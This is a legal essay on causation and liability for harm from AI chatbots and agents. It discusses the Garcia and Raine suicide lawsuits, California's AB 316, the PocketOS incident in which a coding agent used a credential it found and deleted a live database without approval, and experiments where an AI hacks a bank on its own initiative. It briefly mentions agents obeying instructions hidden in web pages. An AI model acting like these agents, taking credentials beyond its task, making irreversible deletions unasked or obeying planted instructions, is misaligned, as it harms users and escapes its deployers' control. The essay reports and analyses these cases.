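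The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, warns that American courts may treat malicious acts, or a malicious person's alterations to a model, as intervening causes that "sever the causal chain". The victim's only claim would then be against a criminal with little money. The institute would make developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. A statute doing this would need to cover intervening crimes explicitly, because a strictly liable developer could otherwise still argue that the attacker alone was the legal cause.

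### When the victim acts

A victim's carelessness usually reduces damages without ending the claim. Pinsent Masons quotes the taskforce's examples of a user who ignores an AI system's instructions and warnings, or who does not step in when errors first appear. Suicide is the hardest case for causation because the victim acts deliberately. American courts traditionally treated it as ending other people's liability, with exceptions for defendants who had custody of the person or had caused an impulse the person could not resist.

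English law has moved further from that rule. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), the police knew a prisoner was at risk of suicide but failed to take a precaution, and he killed himself. A doctor had found no sign of mental illness in him. The House of Lords held that his act did not break the chain of causation, because the police had a duty to prevent that very act. It halved the damages to reflect his share of the responsibility.

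Two American lawsuits over chatbots raise the same issue. In the first, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage the judge had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, so the order does not establish that the app caused the death.

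The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell and so no duty to prevent his suicide. In Florida such a duty usually depends on custody, as when a patient enters hospital, and Garcia conceded that there was none. The judge instead based a duty on the Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others must take care if they can control that risk. Garcia alleged that the companies knew the dangers of the app and released it anyway.

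In this ruling, the court described the risk broadly, as Florida courts do when deciding whether a duty existed. It did not decide whether Sewell's death was closely enough connected to the companies' failings to make them liable, which courts examine later and in more detail.

The order also addresses causation in two other claims. A failure-to-warn claim fails if the person never read the warnings or already knew the danger. Garcia alleged that, had she known the danger, she would have kept her son off the app and sought more help for him, and the judge found this sufficient for now. In the product liability claims, the judge reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", which is a version of the but-for test. Garcia would still have had to prove which design change would have prevented the death.

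The claim against Google tests how far liability can extend to a supplier. As Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, recounts, the technology came out of Google, which later licensed it, rehired key engineers and provided cloud computing. The judge allowed two theories:

- **Component manufacturer.** The maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product, and the integration made the product defective and so caused the harm. Using similar technology that Google had made public would not have been enough, but Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own models and helped to integrate them.
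- **Aiding and abetting.** Google must have actually known of the wrongdoing and given substantial help. Garcia relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of its earlier model, and on computing services that Google had tailored to Character Technologies.

The judge contrasted those services with Twitter's in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where ISIS had used the platform in the same way as everyone else. By that reasoning, a model developer that adapts its model for a single customer's risky product is probably more exposed to liability than a tool provider that offers all its customers one standard interface.

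No jury will decide these points in *Garcia*. In January 2026, court filings showed that the parties had agreed in principle to settle.

The other lawsuit is *Raine v. OpenAI*, in San Francisco. Matthew and Maria Raine sued after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that OpenAI's design choices put engagement ahead of safety, and that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" and drew Adam away from people who could have supported him.

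In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company relied on more than 100 occasions when the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help, and on his statements that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. According to TechSpot, OpenAI also argued that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to the harm "directly and proximately, in whole or in part". OpenAI's terms prohibit users from asking about suicide or self-harm.

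The evidence of Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts concerns factual causation. It would help OpenAI argue that he might have died without ChatGPT, but it would not by itself disprove causation. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes, California follows *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), in which the state's Supreme Court adopted the "substantial factor" test for negligence. Under that test, OpenAI's conduct could be a cause even if it was one of several.

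The argument about misuse is weaker. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the filing as also calling the use "unforeseeable", but a company that writes a rule against a use has usually foreseen it. If the Raines prove that ChatGPT lacked reasonable protection for suicidal users, a user's suicide is among the risks that made the design careless. The hundred referrals are better evidence for OpenAI because they bear on whether the protection was reasonable. The Raines can answer that the referrals also show how often the system had detected the danger before the conversations continued.

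An older California decision could still make the family's case harder. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeals court held that suicide ends a careless defendant's liability if the person who died understood the act and could have controlled the impulse. A court following *Tate* would have to examine Adam's state of mind closely, whereas a court applying § 34 would focus on what OpenAI should have guarded against.

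The case was still in progress in July 2026, when Mandagere discussed it. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported on December 1 that OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco. In one, Charbel Habib alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led to the suicide of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. Habib told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, that the conversations had made Mathias believe someone of his character was bound to suffer. This claim resembles the Raines' if the court describes the risk as a chatbot deepening a vulnerable teenager's despair, but it may not if the court describes the risk as a chatbot helping someone plan a suicide.

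### The comparison with a child

When the agent itself takes the harmful step, the taskforce reaches almost the opposite conclusion from the one it draws about criminals. According to Freshfields, the taskforce acknowledges that an AI system's autonomous act is closer in substance to a human decision than to the working of an ordinary tool. But if that act ended the liability of the people behind the system, there might be nobody left to hold legally responsible.

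The taskforce therefore compares an autonomous AI system with a child. Mandagere explains that a child's limited autonomy does not usually break the chain of causation, even if the child acts deliberately and voluntarily. In *Burfitt v Kille* (1939), for example, a shop sold a pistol and blank cartridges to a 12-year-old boy, who fired the pistol and injured another boy. The shop was liable because the danger of selling a pistol to a child is that the child will fire it.

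The comparison fits a company that gives an agent powerful credentials and leaves it unsupervised, but it is less apt in other ways. A child can be liable in tort, at least if old enough to understand the danger, but an AI system cannot. Courts also excuse children because they do not fully understand what they are doing. If courts disregarded an AI system's choices for the same reason, developers would gain protection as their agents became more capable, because a more capable system would be more likely to break the chain of causation. The better reason for holding the shop liable is that it should have guarded against what the child did, which applies to an agent however intelligent it is.

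The taskforce concludes that the developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The phrase "of the kind" suggests that the risk should be described broadly, but a court would have to decide how broadly. Pinsent Masons quotes the taskforce as saying that much will depend on the system's capabilities and limitations, how autonomous it is, and how closely someone supervised it or should have.

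### What AB 316 bars and what it keeps

In California, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defence that the system acted autonomously. AB 316 added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), described the bill as a simple guardrail and mentioned cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves.

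Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. This covers both a chatbot and an agent that deletes files.

The prohibition is narrow, as the law firm Baker Botts points out. According to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025), the Senate amended the bill on September 2, 2025, to clarify which defences and evidence remain. Under the final text, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant can still present any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

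For a deployer whose agent has deleted a customer's files, the difference would look like this.

| What the deployer argues | Position under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent decided to delete the files by itself, so we are not liable | Barred |
| The customer would have lost the files anyway because its disk was failing | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have foreseen that an agent would do this kind of thing | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
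| The customer left a powerful token within the agent's reach | Allowed, as evidence about comparative fault |
| The agent itself bears 60% of the fault | Probably barred, because the agent is neither a person nor a legal entity |

The first and third arguments overlap, because a deployer can describe the agent's surprising decision to the jury in full, provided that it does so to show that the event was unforeseeable. AB 316 therefore rules out autonomy as an excuse in itself, but the parties can still dispute how broadly to describe the risk. For example, a developer could cite thousands of test runs in which the agent never deleted anything without permission, and the claimant would respond with other incidents in which similar agents did so.

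The statute also does not itself create liability for anyone who acted with reasonable care. The claimant still has to prove every element of negligence or any other claim it brings.

### Can an AI agent ever be an intervening actor?

AB 316 and the taskforce's Statement both encourage the view that an AI agent can never be an intervening actor. The usual argument is that an agent is not a legal person, so it cannot bear responsibility and therefore cannot take responsibility away from anyone else. The Florida judge in *Garcia* made a similar point in a different context, that a chatbot is not a "person" whom the Bill of Rights protects.

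An AI agent cannot bear legal responsibility, but this does not by itself prevent its behaviour from limiting a company's liability. Section 34 applies to forces of nature as well as to people. A flood cannot bear responsibility either, yet a defendant is not liable for flood damage if flooding was not among the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. The victim may then have nobody to sue, and the law accepts this.

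A better argument relies on an agent's purpose, which is to choose its own steps toward a goal the deployer gives it. Giving it that choice creates the risk that it will choose a harmful step, and that risk is usually why a careful deployer would have limited or supervised it. The agent's choices are part of the activity the deployer started, whereas a flood comes from outside. A closer comparison is the runaway locomotive in *Bunting v. Hogsett* (1891), which Abungu cites. A collision sent the engine round a circular track until it crashed again and injured a passenger. The court held that the injury was foreseeable, though it happened in an unusual way.

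So for the companies that build and run an agent, its choice should not count as a free, deliberate and informed act that ends their liability. But its behaviour can still fall outside the risks that made their conduct careless. Suppose a deployer carelessly lets a scheduling agent read private medical records. The agent handles the records properly, but a separate, unknown fault leads it to cancel a patient's operation. The deployer's carelessness created a risk to privacy, so it does not make the deployer liable for the cancellation. The patient would have to show that someone had been careless about scheduling.

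The position is also different for someone who had nothing to do with the agent. If a company leaks its customers' passwords and a stranger's agent uses them to steal money, the agent is the stranger's tool for the theft. The court should ask whether theft was among the risks of the leak, as it would if the stranger had typed in the passwords personally.

Several limits stop liability from extending to everyone who contributed to an agent. In a negligence claim, each defendant must have been careless, and the harm must be among the risks that made its conduct careless. Coincidental harm falls outside those risks. If a company loses a traveller's booking and the traveller takes a taxi instead, the company is not liable for injuries the traveller suffers in a taxi crash, because losing a booking does not make taxis more dangerous.

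A later party's knowledge of a danger can also end an earlier party's liability, even if the later party did not want the harm. In *Taylor v Rover* (1966), a splinter from a badly hardened chisel injured a worker's eye. The worker's superior knew the chisel had already splintered once but left it in use. The court held the employer liable, but not the company that had supplied the chisel. By analogy, a deployer that discovers its agent is ignoring access limits and keeps it running may be the only company liable for the next accident. The developer is more likely to be liable too if it had received the same reports and could have corrected the model for every customer.

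### Who could rely on a later act at PocketOS

Nobody involved in the PocketOS incident wanted the live data deleted, so none of them made a free, deliberate and informed decision to cause the harm. To rely on an intervening act, any of the four companies would have to point to the agent's choice or another company's carelessness.

Neither should succeed if the failings we assumed earlier are proved. Careful training and an approval step both protect against a model sending a destructive request nobody wanted. A delay before deletion protects customers from mistaken requests, whoever or whatever sends them. Keeping tokens out of accessible files protects against their use by anyone who finds them. PocketOS might reply that this last precaution is meant to stop thieves, not its own coding agent. But PocketOS had given the agent access to its files, so the agent was one of the most likely to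 find them.

Anthropic's best argument is that it was entitled to rely on Anysphere to add an approval step and on PocketOS to protect its tokens. This is an argument that Anthropic took reasonable care. If the court rejects it and finds the training careless, the other companies' mistakes will not end Anthropic's liability, since developers know that some customers will be careless. *Taylor v Rover* would help Anthropic only if Anysphere or PocketOS had known that the model took credentials it found and had kept using the model without protection.

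Changing who deletes the data shows how the result depends on the failing.

| How the volume is deleted | Training and missing approval step | Token left in a file | No delay before deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts by itself, as happened | Within the risk | Within the risk | Within the risk |
| The agent follows an instruction that an outsider hid in a web page | Within the risk, because the attack is well known | Within the risk | Within the risk |
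| A former employee copies the token and deletes the volume by hand | Not a cause | Within the risk | Within the risk, if the delay is also meant to stop sabotage |

If California law applied, AB 316 would prevent Anthropic, Anysphere and PocketOS from arguing that the agent had acted autonomously, because they developed or used the AI. The statute might not cover Railway, which only received the agent's request. Railway could therefore use its chief executive's phrase "rogue customer AI" in its defence. That argument would not help much, because a delay is meant to guard against customers' mistaken commands.

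The person who introduced the credential mismatch has a much stronger argument against being held responsible, although the mismatch was also a but-for cause of the deletion. The risk of a wrong credential in a test environment is that the tests stop working. Even if the mistake was careless, the loss of the live database was not one of the risks that made it careless.

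## What experiments show about how people assign causation to AI

In American trials, jurors usually decide both factual and legal causation, so a company that relies on an intervening act will often have to persuade them. Ordinary judgement also matters where no jury sits, because Hart and Honoré based their account of the legal rules on how people commonly talk about causes. English judges have taken a similar view. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (Cheung, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) quotes *Stapley v Gypsum Mines* (1953), a claim over a miner's death, for the rule that causation "must be decided as a properly instructed and reasonable jury would decide it".

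Jurors may think that an AI agent caused a harm even if lawyers argue that its choices never break the chain of causation. Several recent experiments have tested how people divide causation and blame between an AI system and the people involved.

### An AI that chose to hack a bank

The most detailed evidence comes from five online studies with people in the United Kingdom and the United States, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). Most participants read that a widely used AI had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, at a cost of millions of dollars. They rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and ability to foresee the outcome, and the ratings did not have to add up to 100. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party.

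In the first study, 50 people read about a user, Henry Brown, who asked an AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decided on its own to do this by hacking. Participants gave the AI an average causality rating of 80.4 and Brown 42.2. They also blamed the AI more (78.4 against 45.0).

The other four studies had about 160 participants each. In one of them, the human and the AI swapped roles. The table shows the average causality ratings from the remaining three, with those from the first study for comparison.

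| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack (first study) | 42.2 | 80.4 | – |
| The same, with a paragraph about the user's political plans | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| User orders the hack | 82.0 | 62.2 | – |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48.1 | 78.2 | – |
| Careless developer added, user orders the hack | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
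| Careless developer added, AI chooses to hack | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| AI split in two, user orders the hack | 88.7 | Language model 51.8, acting tool 56.7 | – |
| AI split in two, AI chooses to hack | 25.0 | Language model 68.7, acting tool 78.4 | – |

Who chose the illegal means made the largest difference. When Brown ordered the hack, participants judged him the main cause, although the AI still carried it out. Letting the AI choose its own goal as well as the means made no further difference. The AI's score was about the same when Brown asked it for money as when he only told it that he wanted funds for a political campaign and it decided to seek money and power for itself.

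Brown still scored 48 in that version, even though he only mentioned his plans. A court would be unlikely to find him careless, so a middling score on this scale is weak evidence that a juror would hold someone liable.

The causal ratings also differ from the but-for test. When Brown ordered the hack, participants thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without him and without the AI, rating their likelihood at 24 and 22 out of 100. Yet they rated him 20 points higher than the AI as a cause.

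### When human and AI swap roles

Carro and Lagnado then reversed the story, so that an AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the bank himself. Comparing the two versions shows how people rate a human and an AI for doing the same thing.

| Role | Human's causality score | AI's causality score |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 82.0 | 56.3 |
| Carries out the hack as ordered | 84.4 | 62.2 |
| Only asks for money | 50.9 | 27.4 |
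| Chooses to hack when asked for money | 92.7 | 79.5 |

The human scored 13 to 26 points higher than the AI in every role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous and assume that a human remains in control. That would explain why Brown scored higher than an AI that merely obeyed him.

This partly supports the view that the law should trace harm back to people. But participants still rated an AI that chose the hack as much more of a cause of the harm than the user who had asked only for money. They treated the AI's choice much as Hart and Honoré would treat a human's voluntary act, even though the AI cannot be sued.

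Other experiments have produced mixed results. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, a healthcare study that found little difference, and an agricultural study in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision. Judgments about a story involving a bank robbery may therefore not predict how people would judge a medical system.

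### Adding a careless developer

The version with a developer is closer to a real lawsuit because it includes a company that can pay. In the scenario where Brown ordered the hack, the developer had learned from security tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the scenario where the AI chose to hack, the developer had not tested it adequately.

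The developer scored about 80 in both versions, although it was the party furthest from the theft. Its score did not differ significantly from Brown's when he ordered the hack, or from the AI's when the AI chose it. Participants therefore saw both an autonomous AI and its developer as major causes. A jury with the same attitude would not excuse a careless developer just because its product acted unexpectedly.

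The study did not include a careful developer, so it is less clear how participants would judge one. They may have been reacting to the skipped tests rather than to the company's role as developer. The results therefore fit negligence better than strict liability.

Carro and Lagnado also conclude that the developer's presence reduced the user's responsibility, but the evidence for this is weak. They compare Brown's score of 38.1 with his 50.9 in the earlier study, but the earlier story included the paragraph about his political plans and this one did not. The first study also lacked that paragraph, and Brown scored 42.2 there, a difference of only four points that could easily be chance. The developer story also added that Brown had left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping, which may have raised his score.

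### Splitting the AI into two parts

In the last study, the story explained that an AI agent usually consists of a language model that works out the steps and a tool that carries them out. When Brown had ordered the hack, this explanation made little difference to his score. When the AI had chosen to hack, his score was 25.0, compared with 50.9 for the undivided AI.

The political plans complicate this comparison too. Compared with the first study, Brown's score fell by 17 points rather than 26. That drop is still about three times the standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it, although the two groups were recruited separately.

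When the AI was divided into a language model and an acting tool, people saw two strong causes instead of one, and saw the user as less of a cause. Carro and Lagnado report that the division also lowered the AI's own causality score, from 79.5 to 68.7, but this result is less clear because 68.7 is the score of the language model alone. The acting tool scored 78.4, almost as much as the undivided AI.

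Neither the but-for test nor the NESS test would produce this change. The theft required Brown's request, the model's plan and the tool's actions, regardless of how many names the story gave the software. Brown's degree of responsibility in a causal model would also remain at 1.

### Closeness, broken rules and spare causes

Earlier psychology research offers several possible explanations for these ratings. One is that people tend to pick the event closest to the outcome as its cause. Cheung and colleagues tested this in four studies about human criminals, in which one man tells another to attack someone. In the first study, 90 participants assigned 58.4% of the causal responsibility to the attacker and 41.6% to the man who gave the instructions.

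In the fourth study, 384 people rated the attacker as more of a cause than the instigator, even though the attacker did not seem more necessary to the outcome. They put the chance of the same outcome at 14.8% without the instigator and 22.6% without the attacker, and they thought the instigator would probably have found someone else.

Closeness in time cannot fully explain this preference. In the second study, Cheung and colleagues added a later event to some versions, such as the victim dying in a fall because of her injured leg. Both men's causality scores fell slightly, but the attacker's stayed higher. The effect on causality disappeared in the fourth study, which specified what each man had intended. Participants may have been responding to the attacker's physical contact with the victim, or to his last chance to stop.

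An AI that follows orders does not fit this pattern. Participants rated the human attacker as more of a cause than the man who instructed him, but they rated the obedient AI as less of a cause than Brown. This may be because people doubt that an AI can refuse an order as a human can. If so, jurors could become more willing to see AI systems as separate causes as they get used to systems that refuse requests.

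People also give more weight to conduct that breaks a rule. In a well-known experiment, a professor and an administrative assistant both take pens from a receptionist's desk, but only the assistant is allowed to. Later, the receptionist needs a pen and has none. In a repeat of the experiment described in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), the professor scored 4.05 as a cause and the assistant 2.51 on the same scale. Similarly, *MoCa* (2023), which compares causal judgements by people and language models, cites evidence that more people see a machine as a cause when it malfunctions than when it works properly. Whether the deletion is called a malfunction or normal operation could therefore affect how jurors see the agent.

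Carro and Lagnado relate the effect of splitting the AI into a language model and an acting tool to research on redundancy, in which people hold each party less responsible when any one of them would have been enough to cause the harm. The comparison is imperfect because the model and the tool were not substitutes for each other. A simpler explanation is that the story drew attention to two further steps between Brown's vague request and the theft.

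### Where blame goes when the AI cannot take it

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault by percentage among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that both developed and deployed it. About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one of the two cases they judged, although a real verdict must place the loss on people or companies.

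One of the cases resembles the PocketOS deletion. A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix a slow website and gives it the password to a server he shares with an electronics shop. The AI deletes old files to free up space, and most of them belong to the shop. The shop's owner had ignored two emails recommending free backups. Participants assigned the AI some of the fault in 37% of their answers about this case. One participant assigned it 65% of the fault because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no separate fault in the company that made the AI.

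Nguyen and colleagues then told all participants that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. One participant, judging a case about a leaked manuscript, changed their percentages of fault.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| After removing the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In one extreme case, removing the AI reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's. In 71 of the 97 answers in which participants had blamed the AI, the company took on less than the AI's full share. Some of those participants had increased everyone else's share proportionally. In 26 answers, the company received less than a proportional increase would have given it.

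The experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI as an option both times, so some participants may have changed their minds for reasons other than its removal. Even so, the experiment gives claimants' lawyers a reason to say from the start which company let the AI delete the data, rather than saying that "the AI" deleted it.

People may also see a human who approves an AI's work as less responsible when the AI does more of it. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) asked 300 adults about a faulty legal decision. Ratings of the human reviewer's responsibility averaged 5.56 out of 7 when the AI only searched and organised documents, 4.44 when it recommended a decision, and 3.87 when it did most of the analysis. But the reviewer also had less authority and fewer chances to intervene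 as the AI's role grew, so the lower ratings may be reasonable.

### One system or several companies

Each party could use these tendencies in court. Suppose a rental business sues all four companies involved in the PocketOS deletion. PocketOS's lawyer would describe a model from Anthropic that proposed the deletion, an application from Anysphere that sent the request and a service from Railway that carried it out. A lawyer trying to make PocketOS pay would describe "PocketOS's AI agent" and the task PocketOS gave it. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first might reduce the share of responsibility that jurors assign to PocketOS.

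Anthropic might also prefer the detailed version, because the language model in the experiment scored about 10 points below the tool that acted. Anysphere could respond by emphasising that Claude chose the deletion. These predictions come from a study that divided an AI into parts without saying that different companies had made them. Jurors who know which company made each part may think more about what that company should have done.

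A judge could limit the effect by having jurors apply the but-for test to each company's alleged failing in turn. The judge could also tell them at the start that the AI cannot bear any fault. Telling them after they have blamed the AI seems riskier, because some of Nguyen and colleagues' participants moved that blame to the victim.

### How far the results apply to a real jury

All these participants read short stories that left little doubt about the facts. In Carro and Lagnado's story, the AI "took the initiative" and chose to hack "autonomously", so the high scores may partly reflect that wording. In a trial, the companies would dispute such descriptions, and jurors would hear experts disagree about what the agent did and why.

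Participants also answered alone, whereas jurors have to discuss a case, and discussion might correct one person's misunderstanding of AI or spread it to the others. Carro and Lagnado gave no legal instructions, so their participants could use "cause" in any sense they liked. Nguyen and colleagues taught participants simple versions of the tests for carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeability and made them pass a quiz, yet many still blamed the AI. However, 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up, which jurors cannot do when the instructions are difficult.

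The choice of defendants may also matter. Carro and Lagnado asked about all the parties together, which invites comparison. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a paper on how people blame owners and their property, suggests that people who can blame only one party might blame it more. In a lawsuit, the other companies may have settled or be outside the court's jurisdiction, leaving jurors with one defendant.

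In England, a judge sitting alone decides almost every negligence claim. Judges are used to separating factual causation from blame and must give reasons that an appeal court can check. None of these experiments tested whether that experience makes them less likely to treat an AI's choice as the main cause.

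## Proving which component caused the harm

In court, unlike in those experiments, the claimant has to prove what happened. In a civil case, that means showing that each necessary fact is more likely than not to be true. When several companies built and ran the agent, two kinds of ignorance can defeat the claim.

Causation can be hard to prove because evidence is missing. Perhaps nobody logged the agent's steps, somebody deleted the log, or a defendant has it and will not hand it over. Even when the log is complete, it may be unclear what would have happened otherwise. A log of an agent running without a safeguard does not show what the agent would have done with one. If the agent's output varies from run to run, adding the safeguard and repeating the task may prevent the harm on one attempt and not on the next. Mandagere reports that the UK taskforce makes a similar distinction between material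 that people destroyed, altered or never gathered and the opacity of AI itself.

Missing evidence was a small problem in the PocketOS case because nobody disputes which request deleted the volume. But no record can show whether a more carefully trained model would have stopped for confirmation.

### One hundred runs with a safeguard and one hundred without

Suppose a pharmacy's AI agent misreads an unusual prescription and orders ten times the right dose, which injures the patient. The application's maker had carelessly left out a dose check that uses a second model to review each order. An expert gives the agent the same prescription 100 times with the check and 100 times without it. The overdose goes through in 30 of the runs with the check and 60 of the runs without it.

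These runs are strong evidence that the check works in general, since chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 14 runs. They prove less about the run that injured the patient. Of the 60 overdoses without the check, about 30 would have happened anyway. The excess share, meaning the part that the check would have prevented, is

(60 − 30) / 60 = 1/2

So there is a 50% chance that the missing check made the difference to this patient, and the claimant needs more than 50%.

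English judges call this reasoning the "doubles the risk" test. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips said the test treats a factor as the cause if it "more than doubled" the existing risk. The Court of Appeal had said "at least doubled" in the same case. Our patient would lose under Lord Phillips's wording and win under the Court of Appeal's, although only Lord Phillips's matches the arithmetic. The result is also too close to settle with 100 runs of each kind, because the true excess share could be between about 30% and 64%, allowing for chance.

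The calculation assumes that the check never causes an overdose that would not otherwise have happened. If it sometimes did, it would have to prevent more than 30 of the 60 overdoses to bring the total down to 30, and the patient's chances would be better than 50%.

The patient's lawyer could calculate the probability differently. If the variation between runs is pure chance, the run that went wrong is no evidence of how a run with the check would have gone. A run with the check would have been harmless 70% of the time, which seems to be enough. The table compares the two methods. Its third row uses figures that Lord Mackay invented to illustrate a claim over dermatitis, and the last two rows use Lord Salmon's.

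| Harm with the precaution | Harm without it | Excess share | Chance that a fresh run with the precaution would have been harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| 30% | 70% | 57% | 70% |
| 52% | 90% | 42% | 48% |
| 48% | 60% | 20% | 52% |

The second row shows the flaw in the lawyer's method. A useless precaution, or even a blank space added to the prescription, would also have "saved" the patient 70% of the time, because any change gives the agent another chance to get it right. The excess share is the better guide because it counts only the harm a precaution prevents. Lord Salmon had a different objection to the results in the last two rows. He thought it made no sense that an employer that raised the risk from 52% to 90% would escape liability, while one that raised it from 48% to 60% would not.

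A good log allows a better experiment. The pharmacy's log contains the actual order for ten times the dose, so the expert can submit it to the dose check 100 times. If the check stops it 85 times, the court has direct evidence that the check would probably have stopped this overdose, and does not need the doubling test.

This works for safeguards that act late in the process, such as an approval step or a delay before deletion, but not for a claim that the developer should have trained the model differently, because the better-trained model does not exist. An expert would have to build one or argue from the behaviour of other models. Causation will therefore often be easier to prove against a deployer or tool provider than against a model developer, even if the training was the more serious failing.

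The court must also be willing to admit the results of rerunning the system as evidence. McLane Middleton's *Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?* raises the question of whether AI evidence is too unreliable to use if one prompt can produce different outputs. Williams (2026) points out that the US Federal Rules of Evidence do not deal with AI outputs that nobody can trace or reproduce. A series of reruns is less open to the objection about varying outputs than a single output is, because it measures how much they vary.

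### Reading a gap against the party that left it

English courts have a remedy when a defendant should have kept a record and did not. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), the company had broken a duty to measure the noise on its boats. The claimant gave detailed evidence that the noise was excessive, and a captain said more generally that the boats were not that noisy. The Court of Appeal held that in these circumstances a court should judge the claimant's evidence "benevolently" and the defendant's "critically".

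The taskforce suggests that courts could do the same if an application developer should have recorded certain inputs but did not. Suppose the pharmacy's application includes a dose check, but its maker kept no record of whether the check ran. If the pharmacist remembers seeing no warning and the maker insists there was one, *Keefe* is a reason to believe the pharmacist.

*Keefe* does not relieve the claimant of proving the case. The Court of Appeal case *Alexander Johnstone v Fawcett's Garage (Newbury) Limited* (2025) concerned an office worker who died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Her office was across a yard from a workshop where a mechanic blew asbestos dust out of brakes. Her husband argued that, because the garage had no air-monitoring records, the judge should have accepted his expert's much higher estimate of the mechanic's exposure. The Court of Appeal rejected this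 argument because the estimate did not fit the judge's findings about the mechanic's working week. It also noted that, on the evidence, the garage would have had to keep such records for only five years. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 260* (2025) advises claimants to assume they still have to prove their case.

Defendants can also fill gaps in the evidence. CMS Law-Now's *Court of Appeal clarifies approach to findings of fact in noise-induced hearing* (2019) describes a factory worker's claim in which an expert relied on a later noise survey of comparable conditions. An AI company without a log might likewise offer test results from a similar version of its model.

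*Keefe* has a further limit when there are several defendants. If Anysphere had kept no record of what Cursor sent, a court could resolve doubts about it against Anysphere but would have no reason to resolve them against Railway. The claimant might then win only against the company with the worst records, even if another company's component was the main problem.

American federal courts apply a stricter test to lost electronic evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, they can tell a jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to deprive its opponent of it. The rule covers only information that the party should have preserved because it expected litigation, so it does not apply if a company never logged its agent's actions.

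### Inferring a defect from the accident

An accident can itself be evidence of carelessness. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. The court inferred that the warehouse owner had been careless, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows when people take care.

Courts reason similarly about defective products. In the UK taskforce's draft example, a fridge catches fire and burns down a house. The owner has to show that the fridge was defective, but doesn't have to show whether its AI system or an electrical part failed. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers thought this too optimistic. The fridge's manufacturer might blame the maker of an AI chip, probably in another country, and the owner might have to rule out a faulty extension cord. If the fire followed a software update, the owner would have the fridge as evidence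 but not the software.

An agent that orders ten times the prescribed dose has also plainly gone wrong. But no one can tell from the overdose alone whether the model, the application or the pharmacy's data was at fault, so the inference of negligence is weak against a company that controlled only one of them. California's Supreme Court relaxed the requirement of control in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The court required everyone who had been in charge of him to explain what they had done. A victim of an AI agent also cannot see what happened, but the doctors and nurses in *Ybarra* had all taken charge of one patient's care, and companies that never dealt with the victim could argue that they owe no such explanation.

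### Two hunters, many drug makers and one asbestos fibre

Courts have occasionally gone further and held defendants liable without proof that any particular one of them caused the harm.

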